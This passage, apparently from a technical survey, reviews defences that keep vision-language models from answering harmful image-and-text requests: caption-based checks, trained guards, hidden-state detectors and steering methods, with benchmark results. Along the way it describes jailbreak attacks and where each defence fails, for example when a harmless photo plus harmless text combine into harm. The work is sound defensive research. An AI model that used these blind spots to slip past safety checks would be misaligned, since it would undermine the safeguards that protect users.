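If the captioning model also receives the host's text, it can use it to focus on the topping and write, "Noodles with chopped peanuts on top." The language model can then find peanuts in both texts and warn the host. A longer caption written without the request might also mention the peanuts, but nothing would direct the captioning model to the relevant detail, which for other requests might be an expiry date, the height of a balcony or the name on a prescription.

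Gou and colleagues compared the two kinds of description, but only for usefulness. In one example, the question was about the positions of two elephants. The request-aware description gave the positions and led to the right answer, while the general caption left them out and led to a wrong one. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, ShareGPT4V-7B scored 66.1% with request-aware descriptions and 65.8% with general captions. ECSO writes a description only when it flags an answer, which happened for 4.24% of these harmless questions. If the whole 0.3-point difference comes from those questions, it amounts to roughly seven percentage points among them. The example with the noodles makes it plausible that request-aware descriptions also catch more cross-modal harm, but this experiment did not test that.

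Showing the request to the captioning model has its own risks. If a user asks only for a card in colours that match the bowl, the model might describe only the bowl's colours. Asking it to describe anything in the picture that could make the request dangerous would probably be safer than asking for a relevant description, as ECSO does. An attacker can also try to influence what the description mentions, because the captioning model receives the user's text.

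### Several descriptions of one picture

Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, try to lose less of the image by describing several versions of it. DefenSee first processes the picture in three ways:

- **Salient areas.** A method called Score-CAM produces a heatmap of the areas to which a vision network responds most. DefenSee separates the high-response areas from the low-response ones, where an attacker might hide something.
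- **Foreground.** U²-Net, a small pretrained network, cuts out the main object and removes the background.
- **Written text.** BLIP-2, a pretrained image-and-text model, reads any words in the picture.

GPT-4o then describes the heatmap and foreground versions in words. DefenSee places these descriptions, the extracted writing and the user's text in a template that gives the protected VLM the role of security auditor. The VLM must refuse with a fixed sentence if the request could lead to harmful content, and otherwise carry it out safely.

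The last step compares the picture with the question, but GPT-4o writes its descriptions before the user's text enters the process, so the descriptions can omit the peanuts for the same reason a single caption can. Using several versions makes this less likely if a detail stands out in one of them. It may not help when the danger lies in the setting. In the SIUO example of a view from a rooftop, the height matters more than any object, and removing the background could remove the evidence of the height.

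DefenSee also decides whether to run the check at all. It uses CLIP to compare the request with small sets of malicious and harmless examples, and computes

s_mal = highest similarity to a malicious example,

s_ben = 1 − highest similarity to a harmless example.

The thresholds are 0.72 for s_mal and 0.16 for s_ben. In the paper's main text, DefenSee activates when either score exceeds its threshold, but in the appendix both must. The difference matters for cross-modal harm. Under the first rule, DefenSee checks any request whose similarity to every harmless example is below 0.84. Under the second, the request must also look like a known attack, so the peanut invitation would probably go unchecked.

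Wang and colleagues describe DefenSee's threat localisation as interpretable, but the heatmap and foreground cut-out mark the parts of the image that stand out visually, regardless of what the user asks. The experiments do not test whether the marked parts contain the threat.

### DefenSee on MM-SafetyBench

Wang and colleagues compared DefenSee with AdaShield and ECSO on two older open models, MiniGPT-4 (with Llama-2-7B) and a model they call LLaVA-2 (with Vicuna-7B). They used all 1,680 malicious queries in MM-SafetyBench, each with three kinds of picture: a generated scene, typed words, and the two combined. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three kinds of picture.

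| Defence | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.28% | 40.73% |
| ECSO | 43.04% | 35.10% |
| AdaShield-S | 10.34% | 0.50% |
| AdaShield-A | 8.11% | 0.18% |
| DefenSee | 1.40% | 0.08% |

DefenSee clearly leads on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA-2, a fixed warning already stops nearly everything, so the differences are too small to matter. DefenSee wrongly refused about 12% and 14% of 218 harmless requests on the two models. AdaShield-A refused 13% and 28%, and ECSO refused less than 4% on both.

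Each success rate averages the verdicts of two judges. The first counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase from a list of refusal signals, and the second is GPT-4o. The list includes "I cannot", which begins DefenSee's prescribed refusal, so the first judge reliably detects that refusal. It also includes "avoid" and "Hello!", which can also occur in harmful answers. For pictures that combine a scene with words, DefenSee's rate on MiniGPT-4 was 1.79% by the keyword judge alone and 0.92% averaged over both judges, so GPT-4o must have rated almost no answers harmful. For the undefended models, an average near 50% could mean that about half the answers were harmful, or that the two judges gave different verdicts on most of them.

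ECSO does much worse here than in other tests. On the combined pictures, Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 33.3% for LLaVA-2 with ECSO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with ECSO, Gou and colleagues found that 13.6% of answers were unsafe. Ding and colleagues found 15.9%, using a language model trained to detect unsafe text as the judge. Part of the gap probably comes from five scenarios, including legal, financial and health advice, that Gou and colleagues excluded because even text-only language models did poorly on them. The keyword judge counts an answer to a health question as a successful attack if it contains none of the listed phrases, even if the answer is harmless.

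Much of DefenSee's advantage may also come from GPT-4o. AdaShield and ECSO rely on MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA-2 to interpret the image, whereas DefenSee uses GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to describe it. An operator whose VLM is as capable as GPT-4o might gain less from DefenSee. The published results do not compare DefenSee with giving GPT-4o the original image and text and asking whether the request is safe.

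Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that each image module contributes little on its own. On MiniGPT-4 with the combined pictures, the keyword success rate was 1.79% for the full system, 2.26% without the heatmap, 2.26% without the foreground and 1.90% without the text reader. Removing the text reader made a difference of only about two of the 1,680 requests, even though all these pictures contain writing, presumably because GPT-4o can read the words in the other versions of the image. Most of the protection seems to come from GPT-4o's descriptions and the auditor prompt, which all these variants share.

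MM-SafetyBench also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is judging what an ordinary picture means for an ordinary question. Its pictures come from malicious key phrases, and the accompanying text usually asks how to carry out the activity shown, so a check can refuse just by reading the phrase or recognising the activity. Wang and colleagues did not test optimised pixel patterns, which they leave for future work. They also chose the activation thresholds on samples from MM-SafetyBench and the harmless test set, so both results may be somewhat better than an operator would see on new requests.

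### ETA: evaluate, then steer

ETA ("Evaluating Then Aligning") checks both the image and the answer. Before the VLM answers, CLIP compares the image with a text listing common unsafe categories. A similarity of 0.16 or more counts as unsafe. After the VLM answers, a reward model (a language model trained to score answers by human preferences) rates the answer for safety. A score of 0.06 or less counts as unsafe.

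ETA intervenes only if both checks find a problem. It discards the answer and starts a new one with a prefix such as "As an AI assistant," which makes a safe continuation more likely. The prefix alone was not enough, because the VLM often began with a refusal and then went on to give harmful content. ETA therefore has the VLM propose five candidates for each next sentence and keeps the one with the highest score,

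S = α · S_u + S_post.

S_post is the reward model's rating of the answer so far. S_u is the CLIP similarity between the image and the new sentence, which favours sentences relevant to the picture. The weight α is zero for the first sentence and 1/i for the i-th sentence after that. On SPA-VL's harmful questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe response rate fell from 46.0% to 30.9% with the prefix alone, to 32.1% with the sentence search alone, and to 17.0% with both.

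The two checks need only the image and the finished answer, so an operator could run them around a closed model. The steering needs more access, as do other defences that act during decoding. The operator must be able to write the opening of the VLM's answer and sample several continuations of an unfinished answer. If the interface does not allow this, the operator could still run the checks and replace a flagged answer with a refusal.

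ETA is weak against cross-modal harm because it returns the original answer whenever CLIP rates the image safe, even if the reward model rates the answer unsafe. The photograph of sleeping tablets shows an ordinary household object, so an answer that helps the poisoner would probably pass. Ding and colleagues tested several ways of combining the two checks and found that requiring both to flag a problem gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. An operator more worried about cross-modal harm could use the reward model alone, but would then steer more harmless answers. The reward model does not receive the image, so it would also miss the peanut invitation unless the card itself mentioned the peanuts.

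ETA did well against the attacks in its own tests. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unsafe response rate for FigStep's harmful writing fell from 58.6% to 7.8% with ETA and to 37.4% with ECSO. On MM-SafetyBench, ETA and ECSO were almost level at 15.8% and 15.9%. For what Ding and colleagues call a cross-modality attack, the rate fell from 97.5% to 22.5% with ETA but only to 95.0% with ECSO. That attack combines an optimised image with adversarial text, not two ordinary inputs that become harmful together.

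### When several views agree

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) addresses optimised pixel patterns. Its method, Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation, relies on the idea that a pattern that misleads a VLM under one wording of a question may fail under another. In the standard setting, a language model rewrites the question in five ways and breaks each version into three simple questions about visible facts. The language model does not see the image at this stage, so the pixel pattern cannot affect the new questions. The VLM answers all fifteen questions, the language model combines each group of three answers, and a majority vote among the five results decides the outcome.

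In one example, a pixel pattern made the VLM identify a T-shirt as jeans. PDA asked about the main object, its position and the type of garment, and the vote restored the right answer. Over a larger set of attacked images, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQA-v2, a collection of questions about photographs, from 44.5% to 75.4%. On unaltered images, accuracy changed only from 86.2% to 87.1%. When Xu and colleagues optimised patterns against PDA's random paraphrases and sub-questions, accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%. PDA needs only black-box access, and it also raised accuracy for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini on images optimised against LLaVA.

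These tests measure whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. The photograph of sleeping tablets contains no misleading pixels. PDA might turn the poisoner's question into "What is in the picture?", "Does it have a bitter taste?" and "Can a sweet drink hide a bitter taste?" The VLM can answer all of these truthfully, and the answers can agree under every paraphrase, so the vote makes a dangerous answer more reliable. Breaking up the question also separates the tablets from the drink, so the harmful intent may not appear in any single sub-question.

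Wang and colleagues describe JailGuard as creating up to 19 variants of a request and treating large differences between the model's answers as a sign of attack, because attacks tend to be less stable than ordinary requests. A harmful cross-modal request that combines plain words with an ordinary photograph may be as stable as any other request, so JailGuard might not detect it.

Voting on safety verdicts could help, but only if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose each of five checks misses a danger with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, at least three occur together with probability

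10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16,

so the vote roughly halves the risk. If all five checks depend on one caption that omits the peanuts, they fail together, and the vote changes nothing. Five descriptions that each look for a different kind of hazard would be more useful than five paraphrases of the same question.

### What a trained guard adds

A separate guard model can check the image and text before the VLM receives them. If the guard has to be trained, the method is no longer training-free, but the guard still works with any VLM.

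In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu (2025) trained a classifier specifically for cross-modal harm. Few examples of such harm exist, so they built ImpForge to generate them. It starts with a harmful text request and a related harmless picture, then rewrites the text until it looks safe alone but keeps its harmful meaning with the picture. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B to classify each image and text together as safe or unsafe, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training data combined the ImpForge pairs with openly harmful requests and ordinary questions about images.

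With CrossGuard, attacks succeeded on nine of the 167 hand-written items in SIUO (5.39%), which was not in its training data. Without a guard, the attack success rate was 95.81% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 48.92% for GPT-4o and 23.95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team left the ImpForge examples out of CrossGuard's training data, the rate with CrossGuard was 60.33%. Training on openly harmful requests therefore accounted for part of the improvement, and cross-modal examples accounted for most of the rest. On MM-SafetyBench, which was also absent from training, the rate with CrossGuard was 0.38%.

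The result on SIUO is strong evidence that training on this kind of harm carries over to examples that people wrote. It doesn't show that CrossGuard compares the picture with the question, because every SIUO item is dangerous. The harmless test requests came from MMBench, whose questions differ from SIUO's in subject and style. A guard could do well on both by learning to separate ordinary visual questions from suspicious-sounding advice requests. The crossed requests with two dishes and two allergies would be a harder test.

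*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a far smaller detector than CrossGuard. CLIP turns the image into one vector of 768 numbers and the text into another. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text at a time, so VLMShield splits longer texts into overlapping chunks and averages their vectors, giving more weight to chunks that resemble the rest. It then joins the image and text vectors and passes the resulting 1,536 numbers through a three-layer network with about 2.1 million weights, compared with roughly seven billion in CrossGuard's base model.

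Qi and colleagues report that at most 0.19% of attacks similar to the training data got through, and fewer than 2.13% of attacks from other collections. The detector accepted between 96.33% and 100% of harmless requests, depending on the test set. These figures are excellent but hard to interpret, because all 22,400 malicious training examples came from JailbreakV-28K, a collection of attacks, while the 22,000 harmless ones came from two collections of captioned images. The network could therefore learn to recognise which collection a request came from rather than whether it is malicious. Qi and colleagues argue that comparisons across datasets rule this out, since different collections of attacks produce similar features.

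Unlike the linear probes in the four-request control, VLMShield's network has hidden layers, so it could in principle learn that peanuts are dangerous for one guest and shellfish for the other. The training data do little to encourage this, because the network can tell openly malicious requests from image captions without relating the picture to the text. The image vector may also lose small details, as a caption does. If CLIP represents the noodles with and without crushed peanuts almost identically, the later layers have very little information for telling the two dishes apart.

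## Reading a safety judgement from the model's internal states

An operator who runs the VLM on their own hardware can also read its hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the decoder produces for every token as the VLM processes a request. These may already show that the tablets and the drink belong to one plan. A detector that reads them can stop the request before the VLM writes its first word. Which hidden state the detector should read depends on how information moves through the decoder.

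### Why the last prompt token matters

Language models use causal attention, which means that a token can take in information from earlier tokens and from itself, but not from later ones. Let h(ℓ, t) be the hidden state in layer ℓ at position t. Each layer computes it from the layer below:

h(ℓ, t) = F(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t)).

Suppose the host's request about the noodles consists of only six tokens, with the image first.

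| Position | Token | Positions it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image: noodles | 1 |
| 2 | Image: crushed peanuts | 1–2 |
| 3 | Image: table | 1–3 |
| 4 | "peanut" | 1–4 |
| 5 | "allergy" | 1–5 |
| 6 | "okay?" | 1–6 |

If the host writes "shellfish" instead of "peanut", only position 4 of the input changes. In the first layer, the states at positions 1 to 3 depend only on the three image tokens, so they stay the same. Each later layer computes its states at these positions from the unchanged states below, so they stay the same too. The states of the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on a question that comes after them, however many layers the decoder has.

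A detector that reads only the visual tokens is therefore an image filter. The shortcut audit relied on this to measure how much the image alone revealed. The state at position 5 can already depend on the peanuts and the allergy, but later words can still reverse the meaning of a request. Position 6 is the first whose state can depend on the whole image and the whole text.

In a chat model, the last input token usually belongs to a fixed marker that opens the model's turn. The token is the same for every request, but its hidden state differs because it draws on everything before it. It can therefore draw on the full image and text, whichever comes first. If the question comes before the image, the visual tokens can also depend on the question, and the last visual token can draw on the whole request.

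*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the last token's state with the average over all tokens and the average over the last five. Its detectors worked best with the last token alone.

### HiddenDetect: looking for words of refusal

Even if a VLM goes on to comply, its intermediate layers may briefly lean towards a refusal. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measure this with the model's own vocabulary. A decoder turns its last hidden state into a score for every token it could write next, called a logit. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion to the state at the last prompt token in earlier layers:

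1. **Collect refusal words.** The VLM answers a set of harmful image-and-text requests, and frequent refusal words such as "sorry" form a first list. HiddenDetect then checks the five highest-scoring tokens in each layer and adds any related to refusal, until few new ones appear. The published list has 20 entries.
2. **Build the refusal vector.** The vector r has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the listed words and 0 for all others.
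3. **Score each layer.** If p(ℓ) is the vector of logits from layer ℓ, the layer's score is the cosine similarity F(ℓ) = p(ℓ) · r / (‖p(ℓ)‖ ‖r‖). With 20 words, this is the sum of their logits divided by √20 ‖p(ℓ)‖.
4. **Choose the layers.** Six harmless and six harmful example requests show how far the average scores differ in each layer. HiddenDetect uses the range from the first to the last layer in which this gap is larger than in the final layer.
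5. **Decide.** HiddenDetect computes the area under the scores across these layers and flags the request if the area exceeds a threshold.

If three neighbouring layers score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, the area is (0.10 + 0.30)/2 + (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.45. The operator has to choose the threshold.

The list includes "dangerous", "illegal" and "criminal" as well as "sorry", so the score partly measures whether the model associates the request with harm. This is useful when a model makes this association but does not refuse. Jiang and colleagues also found that the signal peaks in later layers for attacks with generated pictures than for text attacks, and that attacks with later peaks succeed more often.

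HiddenDetect's performance depends heavily on the choice of layers. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, it selected layers 16 to 29. On FigStep's images of harmful writing, the AUROC was 0.830 with these layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the unselected layers. In the main test, which used the area instead of a simple sum, the AUROC was 0.846 on the FigStep images and 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench. The average over two text and two image test sets was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL.

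These results probably overstate how well the method would work for an operator. Three of the six harmful examples used to choose the layers have the same format as requests in FigStep or MM-SafetyBench. All the harmless requests in the image tests came from MM-Vet, whose ordinary visual questions look quite different from the attacks. When Hua and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA with other samples, it scored 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench but only 0.577 on FigStep.

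### Comparing a request with harmless and harmful examples

An operator can compare a request's hidden state with those of earlier requests instead of choosing words that signal refusal. One way is to collect the hidden states of harmless requests and flag any request whose hidden state lies far from them. Such a one-class detector needs no examples of attacks, but it also flags harmless requests of an unfamiliar kind.

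Hua and colleagues tested JailDAM, a one-class detector that uses CLIP vectors. In its original test, 95% of the requests it flagged were harmful. When they added harmless requests from fields it had not been trained on, such as questions about medical scans, this share fell to 57% and the AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. JailDAM still caught about 95% of the attacks.

Representational Contrastive Scoring measures an input's distance to both harmless and harmful examples. A question about an X-ray that is far from all the harmless examples still gets a low score if it is even further from the harmful ones.

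To choose a layer, the method uses pairs of text requests that have almost identical wording but differ in safety, such as how to "snipe" the best deals in an online shop and how to "snipe" a person there. It ranks the layers by how clearly the safe and unsafe requests separate, using the width of the gap between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and the distance between the group averages relative to the spread. The best layers were in the middle of LLaVA-1.6-7B (14 to 16) and somewhat later in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (20 to 22).

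A small three-layer network then reduces the hidden state, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 256. Training pulls requests from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart, and separates the average harmless request from the average harmful one. Hua and colleagues propose two ways of scoring the resulting vector, z, for a new request.

**Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD)** treats each training dataset d as a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The distance from z to the cloud is

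D(z, d) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a single number instead of a vector, this would be the distance from the mean in standard deviations. A request 3 units away is only one standard deviation from a cloud with a standard deviation of 3, but six from a cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score compares the nearest harmless cloud with the nearest harmful one:

s = min D(z, harmless dataset) − min D(z, harmful dataset).

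**K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD)** makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every vector to length 1, then finds the 50th-nearest harmless example a and the 50th-nearest harmful example b:

s = ‖z − a‖ − ‖z − b‖.

In both cases, a higher score means that the request is closer to the harmful examples. If an attack lies 0.9 from a and 0.4 from b, KCD gives it 0.5. The X-ray question might lie 1.2 from a and 1.3 from b, which gives −0.1. A one-class detector would use only the first distance, so it would give the X-ray question a higher suspicion score than the attack.

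### Testing on unseen kinds of attack

Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) list the data for their main test in an earlier version of the paper. They trained on 1,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, which included two families of attack from JailbreakV-28K. A third family, FigStep, appeared only in the test, along with 200 images containing optimised pixel patterns. The harmless test requests also came from collections absent from training, including photographs from VizWiz and text questions that sound alarming but are safe. The table gives averages over 20 training runs for MCD and KCD, using the layer where each detector had the highest AUROC.

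| Detector | Model it reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with harmful examples | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| KCD | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| HiddenDetect | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
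| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

Adding harmful examples to JailDAM raised its AUROC by almost 13 percentage points without access to the protected VLM. The comparison with harmful examples therefore accounts for much of the improvement. Hidden states improve detection further, but the modified JailDAM's result contradicts Hua and colleagues' claim that a detector needs them.

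The false-positive rates are high despite the excellent AUROC. MCD wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the harmless requests on Qwen2.5-VL. The threshold, which Hua and colleagues set on data similar to the training set, evidently did not suit the new requests. The rate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points for KCD on LLaVA. Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to training a network with more than a million weights on only 2,000 examples. An operator could reduce false positives with a stricter threshold, but would need harmless requests typical of their own service to set it.

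Neither detector generalised to every unseen attack. When training included no SafeMTData conversations, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually over several apparently harmless messages, both detectors failed on them. Both improved sharply after five to ten examples. Detecting cross-modal harm may also require training examples of it, because the image and text each look harmless on their own.

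### Removing the shift towards compliance

A defence can also change the hidden state without first deciding whether the request is harmful, so that the VLM itself refuses. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, JRS-Rem, in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*.

Wei and colleagues studied requests whose text was openly harmful, and found that the model's internal states formed three separate groups for refused harmful requests, answered harmful requests and harmless requests. Some of the harmful answers contained warnings, for instance that hacking is illegal. They conclude that the VLM recognises the harm, but that the image moves its state from refusal towards compliance. This agrees with the MMAligner experiment, in which the refusal mechanism still worked when an image was present. The harmless and harmful requests came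 from different collections, which may explain part of their separation. The difference between refused and answered requests is harder to explain this way, because both groups came from the same collections.

JRS-Rem uses a direction in the VLM's internal states that points from refusal to compliance. For each layer, Wei and colleagues separately average the states of 50 harmful requests that the VLM answered and 50 that it refused. They subtract the refused average from the answered average and scale the result to length 1 to get the jailbreak direction d.

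For a new request, let h be the state of the last prompt token with the image and h₀ the state without it. The image has shifted the state by h − h₀. The part of this shift that points towards compliance is

s = (h − h₀) · d.

If s makes up more than a fifth of the length of the whole shift, JRS-Rem replaces h with

ĥ = h − s d.

In two dimensions, suppose h₀ = (1, 2), h = (4, 6) and d = (1, 0). The image has shifted the state by (3, 4), which has length 5, and s is 3. Since 3/5 exceeds 0.2, the method subtracts (3, 0) and gets ĥ = (1, 6). This returns the first coordinate to its text-only value and keeps the image's change to the second. JRS-Rem makes this correction at the first step of the answer, and the remaining layers then process the corrected state.

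JRS-Rem cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4% for the combined scene-and-text pictures in HADES, a collection of harmful requests with images. The rate was 29.0% with AdaShield's fixed warning and 31.6% with ECSO. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three judges labelled it harmful. JRS-Rem barely affected ordinary use. The MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, stayed at 64.0%. With AdaShield, these scores fell to 27.3 and 39.5%. The comparison with ECSO is less fair on ordinary requests because Wei and colleagues left out ECSO's first check, which normally lets harmless answers through with the image intact.

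The reverse experiment supports their explanation. When they moved the states of refused requests along d, the VLM gave harmful answers to 67.7% to 80.1% of those requests. The direction therefore influences whether the VLM refuses.

The method's reasoning is less convincing for cross-modal harm. Because d has length 1,

ĥ · d = h · d − (h − h₀) · d = h₀ · d.

The correction thus returns the state to its text-only position along the jailbreak direction. That position favours refusal when the question is openly harmful, but a friendly dinner invitation has the position of a harmless text, and the method does not add the missing signal of harm.

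Tests with harmless text and harmful pictures gave mixed but often good results. On HADES, the attack success rate fell from 67.7% to 3.6% for InternVL-Chat-19B, but only from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rest of the model's internal state still contains information from the picture, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. But the test pictures included harmful keywords, so they are much easier to recognise as dangerous than a picture of an ordinary object such as a bowl of noodles.

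### SSU-Bench: where the verdict forms

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) investigates where a VLM connects an ordinary picture with an ordinary question. Its benchmark, SSU-Bench, consists of pairs of requests that differ in one detail. In the 57 text pairs, the picture stays the same and one word or number in the question changes. For example, the user asks whether it is all right to stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing pictured at the edge of a drop. In the 60 image pairs, the question stays the same and part of the picture changes. In one, the user asks whether they can serve the pictured food to someone with a peanut allergy.

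Two annotators had to agree that every picture and every text was harmless on its own, and that one combination in each pair was safe and the other unsafe. A mask marks the edited region in each image pair, but in 46 of the 60 pairs the editing software also changed pixels outside the mask.

The team asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer "Yes" if a combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. They took P, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", as the model's verdict. They then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another:

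1. Run the model on the safe and the unsafe version, and save the hidden states.
2. Run the unsafe version again, but replace the state at one position in one layer with the state from the safe run. For an edited image region, replace the states of all its visual tokens together.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and record the new verdict.

The team also made the reverse swap, from the unsafe run into the safe one. Recovery measures how far a swap moves the verdict:

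R = (P after the swap − P unsafe) / (P safe − P unsafe).

If P is 0.9 for the safe version, 0.1 for the unsafe one and 0.7 after the swap, recovery is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it raised P to the safe version's value.

In the early layers, swapping the changed word gave a recovery close to 1, and swapping the edited image region also had a large effect. Both effects faded to about zero in deeper layers. Swapping the final token did almost nothing in the early layers, but its recovery then rose sharply within a few layers. For Gemma-3's image pairs, it rose from 0.394 to 0.903 in a single layer.

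The team defines the handoff layer as the first layer in which the final token's average recovery exceeds 0.5. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decoder layers | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Text pairs used for swaps | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| Image pairs used for swaps | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Handoff layer, text pairs | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| Handoff layer, image pairs | 44 | 18 | 26 |

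From the first layer, the final token can draw on the whole request, but its state only begins to control the verdict more than halfway through the decoder. A detector that reads this token too early may miss the connection between image and text. Hua and colleagues set up their detectors using openly harmful text, and the best layer for that text may not be the best for cross-modal harm.

The swaps show that a state can influence the verdict, but not that it is the only state that can. They also cover only pairs in which the model judged both versions correctly. The three models did so for 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 image pairs.

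### A clear verdict can be wrong

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used those mistakes to test whether the final token's state reflects a request's actual safety or the model's judgement of it. For each pair, they computed the average difference between the final-token states of the safe and unsafe versions across all the other pairs. They then scored both requests in the held-out pair by how far their states lay in the direction of that difference. They included every pair, whether or not the model had judged it correctly.

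| AUROC of the same score | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs, model's own verdict | 0.997 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Text pairs, true label | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Image pairs, model's own verdict | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.995 |
| Image pairs, true label | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The figures for the model's own verdict come from the handoff layer. Those for the true label come from the last layer, though they were already stable after the handoff.

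In every case, the score predicted the model's verdict better than it predicted the true label, even though the researchers had used the true labels to find the direction. If the model misses the peanuts and classifies the dish as safe, its final state usually scores as safe too. A detector that uses the same signal will then approve the request for the same reason the VLM does.

This is the most serious difficulty for using hidden states against cross-modal harm. A detector that reads hidden states can catch requests that a VLM recognises as harmful but answers anyway, which seems to be common when the harm is explicit, but it cannot be relied on to correct the VLM's misunderstanding of a picture. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues caution that a correct judgement might still exist elsewhere in the model, and a detector trained on cross-modal examples might find it. Their experiment also told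 the models to judge safety, so the signal could be weaker or appear in different layers in ordinary use, where a user only asks for an invitation.

### What an operator has to fit

The three defences need different amounts of preparation and computation.

| Defence | What the operator fits for each VLM | Trained weights | Extra computation per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Refusal words, layer range, threshold | None | Converting selected states to logits |
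| MCD and KCD | Layer, projection, reference examples, threshold | Over a million | 4.0% to 5.5% of one pass over the prompt |
| JRS-Rem | One direction per layer | None | Two extra passes over the prompt |

HiddenDetect and JRS-Rem are strictly training-free, although both depend on labelled examples. MCD and KCD require a trained projection, but it is far smaller than a guard model such as CrossGuard. All four methods add little delay compared with generating a long answer, and HiddenDetect, MCD and KCD can save time by blocking a request before the answer begins.

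These methods need access to hidden states, so none of them works with a closed commercial model. They are model-agnostic only in the sense that the same procedure can be applied to different models. The operator has to fit the directions and choose the layers and reference examples again for each model, because the numbers in one model's hidden states have no fixed correspondence to those in another's. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that related edits changed the final states of different models in similar patterns, but they did not show that a direction from one model works in another.

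These defences also don't show where in an image the danger is, because they read a single state in which the decoder has already mixed the whole image with the text. Activation patching connects a marked region to the safety judgement, but it requires a safe version of the same photograph. The researchers had made one for each image pair, but an operator who receives a user's photograph doesn't have one.

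## Finding harmful image regions with an external image-text model

GuardAlign finds harmful image regions using a written description of harm instead of the safe photograph that activation patching requires. It uses CLIP to measure how closely each part of an image matches a phrase such as "violent content", then blacks out the closest matches before the VLM receives the image.

### Pictures and sentences in one space

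CLIP learned from image-text pairs from the web to place an image's vector x near the vector z of a matching description. The cosine similarity cos(x, z) measures how close the two vectors are. The same comparison works for a patch of an image, because the image encoder can process a cropped patch like any other image.

An image-text model that gives the whole picture a single score can miss a small object. *AWT* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may miss a cat's face because it also analyses the bench and the grass. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to CLIP's training, which matches whole images to whole sentences without linking particular words to particular regions.

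Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has 16 patches. One shows a knife and has a similarity of 0.30 to a description of violence, while the other fifteen each have 0.10. If the score for the whole picture were the average, it would be

(0.30 + 15 × 0.10) / 16 ≈ 0.11,

which is hardly more than the 0.10 of the same kitchen without a knife. CLIP does not simply average its patches, but a small object can get lost in a similar way.

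A single vector for the whole image can be enough to catch many harmful images. SafeCLIP, the method in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025), compares CLIP's summary vector with descriptions of toxic content. It achieved a defence success rate of 66.9% with 3.2% false positives, but it cannot show which part of the image is harmful.

### Eighty questions about harm

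GuardAlign compares patches with eight categories of content: unsafe, pornographic, violent, political, physical, harmful, illegal and private. Each category has ten wordings, which Zhu and colleagues list in an appendix.

Most of these wordings are surprising choices for CLIP, which learned from descriptions of pictures, because they are questions about content moderation, such as who monitors reports of illegal images or what training data a detector might need. None of the eighty mentions a knife, a gun or a drug, so CLIP has to match a patch showing a knife to a general question about violent content. The "physical" category is even harder to interpret. One of its wordings, "What role do lighting conditions play in revealing physical contents within an image?", could apply to almost any photograph.

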